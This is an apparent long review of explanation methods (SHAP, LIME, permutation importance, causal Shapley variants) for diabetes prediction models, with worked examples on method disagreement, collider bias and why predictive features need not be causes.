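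### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most checked whether the methods matched on the top features, their order and their direction. All but one thought the sizes of the importance values weren't comparable between methods.

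The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four non-medical datasets. One held seven features for 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank highly the features that the other ranked low. Random sampling probably explains little of this, because the researchers used large samples or ran the sampling methods until their results settled. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but two random orderings of seven features would share 71% of their top fives on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, about as many as BRFSS has.

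In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model adds 3 to the score of anyone with a glucose of 126 mg/dL or more, and 20% of the background patients are at or above that level. For a patient with a glucose of 200, the SHAP value of glucose is 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4. LIME, fitted to close neighbours with glucose between 190 and 210, would give glucose a slope of zero, because the score is flat in that range. The SHAP value measures how much glucose raises this patient's score above the average, while the LIME slope measures how much a small change in glucose would change the score.

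Sarpong and Commey recommend ruling out other causes before treating disagreement between explanation methods as evidence against one of them. The analyst should check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and treat unknown features alike, and that more sampling doesn't change the result. Any disagreement that remains after these checks is a real conflict between the methods.

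Finding the cause can still be difficult. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations before and after grouping age into bins. The more the grouping changed a prediction, the more the SHAP value of age tended to change, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was about 0.10. This is consistent with SHAP measuring a level and LIME measuring a slope, because the constant term in LIME's linear formula can absorb a change in level. But LIME's results for the same person also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's, so noise may have hidden a real effect.

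Agreement between explanations doesn't prove they are faithful either, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out. Two methods that both create impossible patients can make the same mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This could spare a clinic conflicting charts, but it changes the model, and the shared explanation would still need testing.

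### High blood pressure in first, eighth and twelfth place

Kishore and Navaneethan compared three methods on diabetes data. They added 100,000 clinical records to the BRFSS file and trained a model with 12 features. Because BRFSS has no blood tests, they gave every survey respondent the same HbA1c, the median of the training data. That one constant filled 71.7% of the column. These are some of the published ranks:

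| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (survey answer) | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| BMI | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| HbA1c | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Eating vegetables | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Heart disease | 12 | 4 | 3 |

HbA1c had a permutation importance near zero, although it helps define diabetes. Kishore and Navaneethan explain that shuffling a column made up mostly of one number changes little. This is a good warning about filled-in data, but it only partly explains the result. The constant made up 71.7% of the column, so a patient had a 51% chance (0.717 × 0.717) of starting with it and also receiving it in the shuffle. Up to half the patients therefore still got a different value. The model probably also relied less on HbA1c than a model trained only on the clinical records would.

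The explanation for high blood pressure is weaker. Kishore and Navaneethan argue that the feature matters mainly in combination with high cholesterol, and that SHAP detects this combined effect but shuffling misses it. But shuffling breaks combinations too, because in the model that requires both high glucose and high BMI, shuffling either column would make the predictions worse. They also write that shuffling blood pressure mostly exchanges one constant for another, as with HbA1c. This is incorrect, because only the clinical records, about 28% of the total, were filled with a constant for blood pressure, and the survey records contain real answers.

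The SHAP and permutation rankings may not describe the same model. The final score comes from a logistic regression that combines a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, but the paper's algorithm for explaining each patient's prediction computes SHAP values from the random forest alone. If the SHAP ranking was calculated the same way, it describes only the random forest, while the permutation ranking may describe the combined model. In one published version of the combined model, the random forest has a coefficient of −1.05, so a feature that raises the forest's score would lower the final score.

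The statistics don't settle the matter either. With 12 features, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The last column below recalculates the correlations from the published ranks and scores:

| Methods | Published correlation | Published p-value | Correlation recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and permutation | −0.46 | 0.141 | −0.45 |
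| SHAP and LIME | 0.24 | 0.737 | 0.12 |
| Permutation and LIME | 0.15 | 0.350 | −0.30 |

A correlation of 0.24 can't have a higher p-value than a correlation of 0.15 when both are calculated from the same number of features. The p-values should be about 0.45 and 0.64, respectively. The article also has two sets of coefficients for the same logistic regression. LightGBM has 42% of the weight in one set and 81% in the other. A sentence about the tuning still contains the template text "[did not materially affect/did affect]".

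Kishore and Navaneethan call the disagreement preliminary, but these errors warrant more caution than that. The study is an example of how a diabetes paper can rank one feature first, eighth and twelfth, but it can't show how much of the spread comes from the methods, the filled-in values or mistakes in the analysis.

### Can a decisive feature have a SHAP value of zero?

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are calculated exactly. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they compare SHAP with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. They show that a relevant feature can have a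 Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature in the same model has a nonzero value.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two yes-or-no features. With medical labels added, the model's scores are:

| | No family history | Family history |
|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| High glucose | 1 | 1 |

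A patient with high glucose and a family history scores 1. High glucose guarantees that score, so glucose is relevant and family history is not. If all four combinations of glucose level and family history are equally common, the average score is 0.75. Learning only that glucose is high raises the expected score from 0.75 to 1. If the family history is already known, learning that glucose is high lowers the expected score from 1.25 to 1. These changes of +0.25 and −0.25 average to zero, so glucose gets a SHAP value of 0 and family history gets 0.25.

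Glucose's score of exactly zero depends on the equal frequencies. If 20% of people have high glucose, 25% have a family history and the two are independent, glucose gets 0.2 and family history gets 0.6. The irrelevant feature still gets the higher score, so more realistic background data don't remove the problem.

The example proves that SHAP can't be read as a list of the features that guarantee a prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes further, claiming that using Shapley values will "inevitably" lead people to overlook important features. Constructed examples show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in diabetes models. The paper also mentions experiments that found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. Part of that disagreement may come from the reference population, because a calculation that weights every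 combination of feature values equally differs from one that uses real background patients.

One reply is that SHAP correctly calculates what it was designed to calculate. In the example, family history does account for the patient's distance from the average. Sarpong and Commey attribute such failures in general to using a method for questions it was not designed to answer. This reply supports the calculation, but it does not justify labelling a chart "reasons for this prediction", which many doctors would read as a list of what decided the score.

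Other researchers accept the criticism and keep Shapley's rule but change the payoff. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests alternative measures, and Létoffé and colleagues propose a payoff based on logical guarantees. If a group of features is worth 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, glucose gets 1 and family history gets 0.

Logical relevance also has drawbacks. A guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of values, including combinations no patient could have. If any change in a probability counts, a feature that can move the risk from 31.0% to 31.1% is as relevant as one that can move it to 80%. The analyst can ignore changes below a chosen threshold, but the list of relevant features then depends on the threshold.

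### What SHAP values can't show about the model's response

A doctor may want to know whether the model's score would fall if the patient's BMI fell. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP values can't show this in general. The proof covers every method that shares two properties with SHAP: the values add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score, and in an additive model each value depends only on its own feature.

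A feature's SHAP value doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly. Suppose a model uses only glucose, its average score over the background patients is 0, and a patient with a glucose of 150 scores 2. The SHAP value of glucose is then 2, because no other feature shares the difference. But the score could be rising at 150, from 1.9 at 145 to 2.1 at 155, or falling from 2.1 to 1.9. The SHAP value is the same in both cases, as long as the average stays at 0.

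Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an explanation like a diagnostic test. The user has to decide from the SHAP values, for example, whether the model's score rises or falls with BMI. The theorem shows that without further knowledge of the model, no rule for making that decision can guarantee better results than random guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

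The result concerns worst-case guarantees, so SHAP values may still point in the right direction for many ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to unusual models. Linear models are an exception because each feature has one slope everywhere. The proof requires models that can take many piecewise linear shapes, as neural networks can. Boosted trees produce steps instead of slopes, so they don't automatically meet this condition, but the glucose example also works with steps.

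Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing how a model responds by running it repeatedly with different inputs. Recalculating a patient's score with a different age is a direct check of this kind.

### Takefuji's comments on SHAP

Takefuji has published a series of comments on papers that rank features with SHAP. Takefuji argues in them that researchers can check a model's predictions against known diagnoses but have no known answers for checking feature importance. This is true of a feature's importance in the disease, which is a good reason not to treat a high AUC as proof that a ranking is medically right. It is only partly true of faithfulness to the model, because researchers can rerun the model or test the explanation method on simulated data whose formula is known.

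Takefuji also argues, correctly, that SHAP inherits the model's errors and biases and that different models produce different rankings. If a model treats missing insulin values as zeros, SHAP will explain how the model uses those zeros. Rankings are unstable even among near-equal models, which supports the second point.

Takefuji's remedy is less convincing. It uses statistics such as Spearman's rank correlation, reported with p-values, to measure how each feature relates to the outcome without a prediction model. These statistics don't describe the model, so they can't replace SHAP as an explanation of a score. A simple correlation also misses effects that depend on combinations of features, and it can be zero when risk is high at both ends of a feature's range. The p-values are little help in large surveys, because with the 253,680 BRFSS records a correlation of 0.004 is already significant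 at the 5% level. The statistics are a useful check on whether a feature is associated with diabetes, but confounders affect them just as they affect the model.

### A faithful account of a weak model

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and clinical correlates of diabetes in hospitalized heart failure patients*, studied 2,008 people in a Chinese hospital, 466 of whom had diabetes. They trained XGBoost and a random forest to identify the patients with diabetes, using features that were significant in a logistic regression. White blood cell count ranked first by SHAP in both models, followed by potassium and HDL cholesterol.

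XGBoost had an average training AUC of 0.840 but a test AUC of only 0.622. The random forest's figures were 0.872 and 0.656. Much of what the models learned from the training patients didn't apply to the test patients.

Even perfectly faithful SHAP values would describe the patterns the model memorised as well as the real ones. They show what moved the score, which is only loosely related to who has diabetes. A doctor could correctly learn that a high white cell count raised a patient's score and still know little about whether that patient has diabetes.

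The two models' matching rankings add little support, because both learned from the same patients and the same preselected features. The association between white cell count and diabetes is probably real. Patients with diabetes had an average count of 8.13, compared with 7.06 in the others, and the difference remained after adjustment for other features. But white cell count ranks first only as the strongest of several weak predictors. The two groups' counts overlap heavily, and if both were normally distributed, white cell count alone would have an AUC of about 0.58.

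*Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data* (2025) argues that feature rankings from weak models can be valid under some conditions. Its experiments weakened models by removing either features or records, then compared the new rankings with the original ones. When records were removed, the rankings changed more as performance fell. Removing features generally changed the rankings less, so a model that is inaccurate because it lacks important measurements can still rank the remaining features sensibly.

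Both conditions seem to apply to the heart-failure study. The models had no glucose or HbA1c data, which limits how well any algorithm could do. Logistic regression reached an AUC of only 0.659, which also suggests that the available features carry limited information. XGBoost's AUC fell by 0.218 from training to test, a sign that there were too few patients for such a flexible model. The order of the top three features may be right for this hospital, but the lower ranks deserve little confidence. A ranking from a model with a low AUC can still be useful, but it only compares features that, even together, identify diabetes poorly.

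### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the search for better explanations is often unnecessary. The argument has four main steps:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions need a correct account of how a model reaches its predictions.
2. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be correct everywhere. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
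3. When the features are meaningful, as age and blood tests are, a transparent model can usually predict about as well.
4. A transparent model is its own explanation, so the account is always faithful.

A clinic should therefore use the transparent model from the start.

The claim that explanations must be wrong somewhere fits LIME best, because LIME replaces the model with a simpler one for cases similar to the patient's. SHAP values summarise the model's behaviour without replacing it. They can be calculated exactly and still leave out what a doctor wants to know, such as how the score would change if the patient's BMI were lower. Either method can therefore leave the doctor with a wrong or incomplete understanding of the model.

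Whether transparent models predict as well is a question for data:

| Study | Transparent model | AUC | Complex model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kishore and Navaneethan | Logistic regression | 0.832 | XGBoost | 0.852 |
| Türkoğlu Genç and Yildiz | FINDRISC points | 0.833 | CatBoost with 15 more features | 0.840 |
| Li and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.659 | Random forest | 0.656 |

The complex model improves AUC by 0.02 at most. In Kishore and Navaneethan's test set of 70,736 people, the confidence intervals don't overlap, so XGBoost's advantage is probably real, but it amounts to two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred. The heart-failure study slightly favours logistic regression, perhaps because the regression's AUC may come from the same patients it was fitted to. Transparent models aren't necessarily accurate, since a single decision tree reached an AUC of only 0.763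 on Kishore and Navaneethan's data.

Khokhar and colleagues combined a random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM and reached an AUC of 0.975 on BRFSS, where Aich and colleagues got 0.823. These algorithms are standard, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The 0.975 should be checked independently before it is used as evidence against transparent models.

SHAP can lead researchers to choose an opaque model over a simpler one. In *Machine learning-based prediction of prolonged length of stay in older patients*, Zuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) predicted long hospital stays for 27,629 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease. XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.819 in training to 0.753 in validation and 0.728 in later patients. Logistic regression did about as well in validation and overfitted less. The researchers still chose XGBoost, partly because SHAP could explain it. But SHAP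 also works on logistic regression, whose coefficients would have shown the whole calculation without it.

Rudin's last step is the easiest to overstate. Clark and colleagues (2025) found that people can misread additive models too, because these models may give weight to suppressor variables, which improve predictions without being related to the disease themselves. The curve for such a feature correctly shows how it changes the score, but a doctor may conclude from it that the feature is linked to diabetes.

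Correlated features cause a similar problem in the simplest linear model. For example, one of two identical glucose columns may have a weight of −0.5. Anyone can calculate exactly how that weight affects the score, but it doesn't mean that higher glucose lowers the risk of diabetes.

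## Why a feature that predicts diabetes need not cause it

A feature ranking can be stable and describe its model correctly, yet still mislead a doctor about the disease. The mistake is usually a chain of inferences:

1. BMI ranks high in the explanation.
2. BMI is therefore a risk factor for diabetes.
3. Lowering a patient's BMI will therefore lower that patient's risk.

Lowering BMI probably helps prevent diabetes, but BMI's high importance ranking doesn't establish that. The number of HbA1c tests a patient had last year can also rank high, and ordering fewer tests wouldn't prevent diabetes.

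In *Machine learning for post-acute pancreatitis diabetes mellitus prediction*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2023) studied 820 people admitted to Chinese hospitals with acute pancreatitis, 68 of whom developed diabetes. They fitted a logistic regression with nine features and wrote that Shapley values can "identify key causative factors that can be targeted" in treatment. But their scoring chart counts low HDL cholesterol as lowering the risk of diabetes, although low HDL is usually a warning sign. Anyone who read the chart as a list of causes would try to lower the patient's HDL. At one point the text contradicts the chart and names low HDL as the largest contributor to positive predictions. Median HDL was nearly the same in people who developed diabetes (0.995 mmol/L) and those who didn't (1.02 mmol/L), so the feature probably got its weight from the way it combines with the others.

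More often, a paper's wording implies causation. *Predicting the Risk of Incident Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus in Chinese Elderly* describes a positive SHAP value as a contribution to a higher risk of diabetes, when it is a contribution to a higher predicted risk. *Machine learning for predicting emergency department visits* calls the features behind its SHAP values "key modifiable risk factors" that could guide preventive action. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence-based methods for diabetes risk prediction*, Mohsen, Al-Absi and colleagues (2023) found that none of the 40 studies they reviewed drew causal conclusions from its feature ranking, yet they suggest that rankings can help doctors "identify areas to target for intervention and prevention". *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* instead warns that its top features may only be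 markers of severe disease or complicated treatment.

### What each inference needs

"Risk factor" can mean either a cause of a disease or a marker, something more common in people who get the disease. A feature's high importance rank is evidence that it is a marker only if the model predicts well and the explanation is stable and faithful to the model. Even then, a feature unrelated to diabetes can rank high, as the breakfast example below shows.

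Before treating a predictive feature as a cause of diabetes, a doctor has to rule out other explanations for the association. Something else may cause both, the disease may have changed the feature, or the association may come from how hospitals select and record patients.

Even a feature that causes diabetes may be a poor target for treatment. Nobody can lower a patient's age, and some damage remains after its cause is gone. The effect of changing a feature also depends on how doctors change it. For example, a diuretic lowers BMI by removing water but not fat.

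Sarpong and Commey collect three causal claims from published papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that it matters more than another feature in the underlying phenomenon. They find that no standard explanation method supports any of these claims without strong assumptions about how the data arose.

### Causal effects, confounders, mediators and colliders

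The causal effect of BMI is the difference between a patient's risk if their BMI were set to one value and their risk if it were set to another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation separates this from what a prediction model learns:

- P(diabetes | BMI = 35) is the share of people with diabetes among those who have a BMI of 35.
- P(diabetes | do(BMI = 35)) is the share who would have diabetes if everyone's BMI were set to 35.

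A feature can predict diabetes without causing it when the two have a common cause, called a confounder. Suppose half the people in a town are older. Of the older people, 60% have high blood pressure and 20% have diabetes, compared with 20% and 5% of the younger people. Within each age group, blood pressure and diabetes are unrelated. Overall, 16% of people with high blood pressure have diabetes, compared with 10% of the others, although lowering blood pressure would prevent no cases. A model that includes age can ignore blood pressure, but one without age will use blood pressure as a stand-in, and SHAP will correctly show that high blood pressure raises the model's score. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* (Barki, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for cancer, where advice to change a feature that only stands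 in for something unchangeable can mislead.

If inactivity leads to diabetes only by raising BMI, then BMI is a mediator, a step between the cause and its effect. A model that already includes BMI gains nothing from activity data, so activity can have a permutation importance of zero even though becoming more active would lower the patient's risk. A feature's importance rank, whether high or low, therefore does not show whether the feature causes diabetes.

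A collider is a variable that two others both influence, and hospital admission is a common example. Suppose 10,000 people include 1,000 with diabetes and 1,000 with a broken leg, and the two conditions are unrelated. The hospital admits everyone with a broken leg, a fifth of the other people with diabetes, and 1% of everyone else. Among those admitted, 10% of patients with a broken leg have diabetes, compared with 69% of the rest. In the hospital's records a broken leg therefore seems to protect against diabetes, because patients without one were usually admitted for another reason, often diabetes.

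### Features that record the disease or the doctor

In reverse causation, the disease changes the feature. Undiagnosed diabetes can raise blood fats, and it can cause weight loss because glucose that the body can't use leaves in the urine. After a diagnosis, people may change their diet or stop drinking. In a survey that questions each person once, these changes can make vegetables look harmful or alcohol look protective.

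Reverse causation can affect forecasts too. One of the studies that Mohsen and colleagues reviewed lists metformin, a drug that lowers blood glucose, among its predictors of future diabetes. Doctors prescribe it to people whose glucose is already a concern, so people who take it may well be diagnosed more often. It would be dangerous to conclude that they should stop taking it. Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, had serious concerns about the quality of six of their eight main studies, chiefly because these measured everything at one time or relied on self-reported diagnoses.

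Hospital and insurance records also reflect doctors' behaviour. Doctors order blood tests mainly for patients they expect to have abnormal results, as *Testing bias in clinical databases* explains. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on a standard scale of physical health) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1).

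A model can predict diabetes from how often a person has been tested for it. *Use of artificial intelligence for public health surveillance* describes a French model with 23 features, five of which count glucose tests, HbA1c tests and eye examinations. French guidelines recommend HbA1c tests for managing diabetes, not for diagnosing it, so a high count may mean a doctor had already diagnosed the disease. Without the five features, the model found 81% of the cases, but its accuracy was only 65%.

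Testing patterns aren't always so informative. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for prediction*, which covers type 2 diabetes in patients with mental illness, describes a model that used only whether each patient had been tested, not the results. Its AUC was 0.60, better than guessing but poor.

Treatment records can produce odder rankings. *A novel electronic health record-based, machine-learning model to predict severe hypoglycemia* selected from 258 features to predict dangerously low blood glucose in older adults with diabetes. Not taking lipid-lowering drugs ranked first, ahead of insulin use, and the number of inpatient records and an "urgent" triage category were also in the top five. Insulin can cause low glucose directly. Not taking a lipid drug is more plausibly a marker of frail patients whose doctors have stopped long-term preventive treatment, although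 the ranking can't confirm that. The number of inpatient records and the triage category aren't things a doctor could treat.

### The breakfast example

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that a harmless feature can look protective even without confounding, reverse causation or biased records. In their invented example, patients have a blood test for diabetes but ignore the instruction to skip breakfast:

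glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten at breakfast, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrate and diabetes are unrelated, so carbohydrate alone does not help predict diabetes.

Suppose a patient who ate 50 g has a glucose of 130. The average after eating that much is 85 + 20 = 105 without diabetes and 145 with it, so the reading is 25 above the first average and 15 below the second. With bell-shaped noise, this reading is e^((25² − 15²) / 200) = 7.4 times as likely in a patient with diabetes as in one without. The odds of diabetes before the test were 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of 1.30, a probability of 57%.

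If the patient had the same reading after eating 60 g, the two averages would be 109 and 149. The reading would then be only 1.5 times as likely with diabetes, and the probability of diabetes would be 21%. The larger breakfast accounts for more of the glucose, so the reading is weaker evidence of diabetes.

SHAP turns this into a negative value for a large breakfast. Martin and Haufe use the conditional version. Carbohydrate changes nothing when it comes first, because the probability stays at 15%. When it comes after glucose, it moves the probability from 17.7%, the figure for all patients with a glucose of 130, to the final prediction. Its SHAP value is half of that move:

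| Breakfast, with a glucose of 130 | Probability of diabetes | SHAP value of carbohydrate | SHAP value of glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 57% | +19.4 points | +22.2 points |
| 60 g | 21% | +1.6 points | +4.3 points |
| 70 g | 5% | −6.3 points | −3.6 points |

A beeswarm plot of these values would put people who eat large breakfasts on the left, and a reader could conclude that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

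Marginal SHAP has the same problem. The best possible model for these data is a logistic regression with log-odds of 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7, so marginal SHAP assigns a 70 g breakfast a value of −0.16 × (70 − 60) = −1.6.

Carbohydrate eaten at breakfast is a suppressor here because it removes unwanted variation from glucose. Glucose is the collider because both breakfast and diabetes raise it, so these two causes become negatively associated once the model holds glucose fixed. The model should use carbohydrate, because adding it to glucose raises the AUC from 0.977 to 0.998. Shuffling carbohydrate would lower the AUC to 0.949, so permutation importance also identifies it as important.

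The example is simplified, but the same thing can happen whenever a test result has a second cause. For instance, iron-deficiency anaemia can raise HbA1c without raising glucose, so a good model that includes both HbA1c and anaemia may give anaemia a negative weight.

Clark and colleagues, who found the same misreading in their work on additive models, suggest judging each feature on its own relation to the outcome. That removes collider bias, and carbohydrate would get an importance of zero. But it can miss features that predict the outcome only in combination. If a disease affects everyone with exactly one of two gene variants and no one else, and each variant is present in half the population, neither variant predicts the disease alone, but the two together predict it perfectly.

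### A simulation in which high BMI looks protective

In Martin and Haufe's other diabetes example, a real cause of diabetes appears to lower the risk. They simulate patients whose risk rises with BMI, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35. BMI and diabetes both raise the patient's average blood sugar and glucose reading. When they train XGBoost models to predict diabetes from BMI and these two measurements, high BMI gets negative SHAP values, meaning that it lowers the predicted risk.

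In the simulation, a high BMI can lower the predicted risk of diabetes once average sugar is known, because weight alone can account for a high reading. Average sugar without diabetes is about 11 at a BMI of 25 and 17 at a BMI of 35, and diabetes adds 10 to either. If two patients both have an average sugar of 17, the one with a BMI of 25 has a more than 99% chance of having diabetes, while the one with a BMI of 35 almost certainly doesn't have it. In BMI's SHAP value, a third of the weight goes to the case where neither sugar measurement is known, and there a high BMI raises the risk. The other two thirds goes to cases where one or both are known, and there a high BMI often lowers it.

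These sugar levels aren't realistic, and in published rankings a high BMI normally raises the score. The simulation shows that the sign can flip, but not that it often does. Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features to see how general the mechanism is. Adding a second feature to the regression usually changed the first feature's coefficient substantially when the second was mainly a collider.

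### Causal versions of Shapley values

Several methods try to repair SHAP by adding causal knowledge, normally as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They change different parts of the calculation:

- Causal Shapley values, from Heskes and colleagues (2020), set the known features to the patient's values and let the others respond as the graph says they would.
- Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues (2020), average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.
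- Do-Shapley values, from Jung and colleagues (2022), replace the model's output with the disease itself and measure how it would respond if someone set the features.
- cc-Shapley values, from Martin and Haufe, leave the feature being explained as observed but set all the others by intervention.
- Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, learn the graph from the data and multiply each feature's credit by its estimated causal strength.

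For the patient with a glucose of 130 and a 70 g breakfast, they give these results, in percentage points:

| Method | Causal knowledge needed | Carbohydrate | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | None | −6.3 | −3.6 |
| Causal Shapley values | Full graph of the features | −16.5 | +6.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Which features come first | 0 | −10.0 |
| Do-Shapley values | Full graph, including the disease | 0 | 0 |
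| cc-Shapley values | Full graph, including the disease | 0 | −3.6 |
| Causal SHAP | None in advance, but no hidden causes | Undefined | Undefined |

Causal Shapley values make the breakfast problem worse. They describe the model's output, which does fall if someone raises carbohydrate and holds glucose at 130. Knowing that breakfast raises glucose doesn't help, because the model's own formula is misleading. Causal Shapley values do better when the features come before the outcome. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compared the results of several methods against known causal effects in simulated systems. For features with no causes of their own in the graph, causal Shapley values followed the true effects closely, conditional SHAP much less so.

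Martin and Haufe show that asymmetric values, which handle the breakfast example well, are inconsistent in other cases. The values give diet credit if it affects weight and weight affects diabetes, but they give HbA1c none if diabetes raises glucose and glucose raises HbA1c. HbA1c gets no credit because glucose comes first in the order and already carries all of HbA1c's information about diabetes, even though HbA1c alone is a strong sign of the disease.

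Do-Shapley values give zero to both features, since neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes in this example. Martin and Haufe criticize the method for this, because glucose is clearly informative. The zeros are right for a doctor deciding what to change, but they don't help one who wants to know which features indicate diabetes.

cc-Shapley values remove collider bias in both of Martin and Haufe's examples. In the BMI simulation, a BMI of 35 gets about +14 points. The price is that the values no longer add up to the prediction. The breakfast patient's score is 10 points below average, and the values account for only 3.6 of them. They also leave some confounding in place. In the town where age drives both blood pressure and diabetes, a person with high blood pressure would still get +1.9 points for it, because the calculation includes the raw association. A positive cc-Shapley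 value is therefore not a causal effect either. The method is also slow, since it fits two models for each feature and each set of other features, up to 2,048 models for the eight Pima features.

All of these methods except *Causal SHAP* depend on someone drawing the right causal graph. Ng and colleagues instead try to learn the graph from the data, using a causal discovery method called the PC algorithm. It starts with a line between every two variables and deletes a line when a statistical test finds the two unrelated, or unrelated once other variables are held fixed. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining lines from the pattern they form. In their simulated data, smoking and stress both raised lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, but coffee had no effect on cancer. KernelSHAP gave coffee an average score of 1.95, while *Causal SHAP* gave it zero.

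*Causal SHAP*'s advantage nearly disappeared on two real datasets. The researchers added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AUC was 0.859 with the *Causal SHAP* order and 0.855 with the KernelSHAP order, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The test also measures only prediction, so it can't show whether the causal claims are right.

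Ng and colleagues didn't test the breakfast example, but their formulas imply the result. The PC algorithm should find the correct graph, because carbohydrate and diabetes are unrelated until glucose is held fixed, which identifies glucose as a collider. Neither feature then has a causal path to diabetes, so both have a strength of zero. The method scales its values by dividing by the sum of the strengths, which here means dividing zero by zero.

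The BMI simulation is even harder because all four variables are directly linked. The algorithm has no missing links to use, and all 24 possible causal orders of the variables fit its tests equally well. Other algorithms can sometimes choose among these orders, but they need further assumptions, such as linear relations with noise that isn't bell-shaped. Ng and colleagues also assume that no hidden variable influences the data. That assumption is usually unsafe for diabetes datasets, which rarely record genes, diet and income together.

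### What-if advice

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in a patient's inputs that would have changed the model's prediction, for example "with a BMI of 29 instead of 33, your score would be below the threshold". Patients may find this clearer than a SHAP chart, and it correctly describes the model, but they can easily mistake it for a forecast of what would happen if they lost weight.

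The model gives the breakfast patient, with a glucose of 130 and a 50 g meal, a score of 57%. Changing only the carbohydrate input to 60 g lowers the score to 21%, so a program looking for the easiest way to lower it might suggest eating more carbohydrate. But if the patient had really eaten 10 g more, their glucose would have been 134, and the score would still have been 57%. Counterfactual programs usually hold the other inputs fixed, even though eating more carbohydrate also raises glucose.

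A feature can change without the disease changing. Suppose a clinic's model uses glucose alone, and a patient who ate 60 g has a reading of 130 and a score of 18%. If the patient skips breakfast before a repeat test, the reading should fall to about 106 and the score to 0.2%, but whether they have diabetes won't have changed.

Real advice about weight has both problems. Losing weight would probably also change glucose and blood pressure, so changing BMI alone may understate the fall in the score. The weight the model gives BMI may also include the effects of confounders such as diet, which would overstate the fall in the patient's risk. Karimi and colleagues have proposed what-if methods that use a causal graph to update the other features. These would fix the breakfast advice, but they need the same graph as the causal Shapley methods.

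*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the credit for a what-if change among features that act together. It compares a healthy person and an ill person from a heart disease dataset who differ in cholesterol, in the highest heart rate reached during exercise, and in a sign of strain on an exercise heart trace. By this method, cholesterol slightly weakens the combined effect of the three features, and the paper warns that a cruder method could direct treatment at the wrong one. But even the better division describes only the model. The comparison is between two different people, not one person before and after treatment, and the heart rate and the trace are probably signs of heart disease more than causes of it. Whether to treat cholesterol doesn't depend on how this credit is divided.

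### When prediction is enough

One could reply that prediction models were never meant to find causes. A clinic that can afford blood tests for only some of its patients wants to test those most likely to have diabetes. Age helps identify them even though nobody can change it, and recording breakfast makes the breakfast model more accurate. If the score is wrong, the blood test will usually reveal it.

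This reply is sound as long as the decision depends on the score, not the reasons for it, and the patterns the model learned still hold where the clinic uses it. Patterns that come from doctors' habits are the least likely to hold. If a clinic starts testing everyone over 45, a recent HbA1c test is no longer a sign that a doctor suspected diabetes. A model that relies on test counts will also give low scores to people who rarely see a doctor, including some with undiagnosed diabetes, the people a screening programme is meant to find.

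Using the model can also change the patterns in the data. If doctors treat everyone with a high score and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will develop diabetes. A model retrained on the new records could then link their features to low risk.

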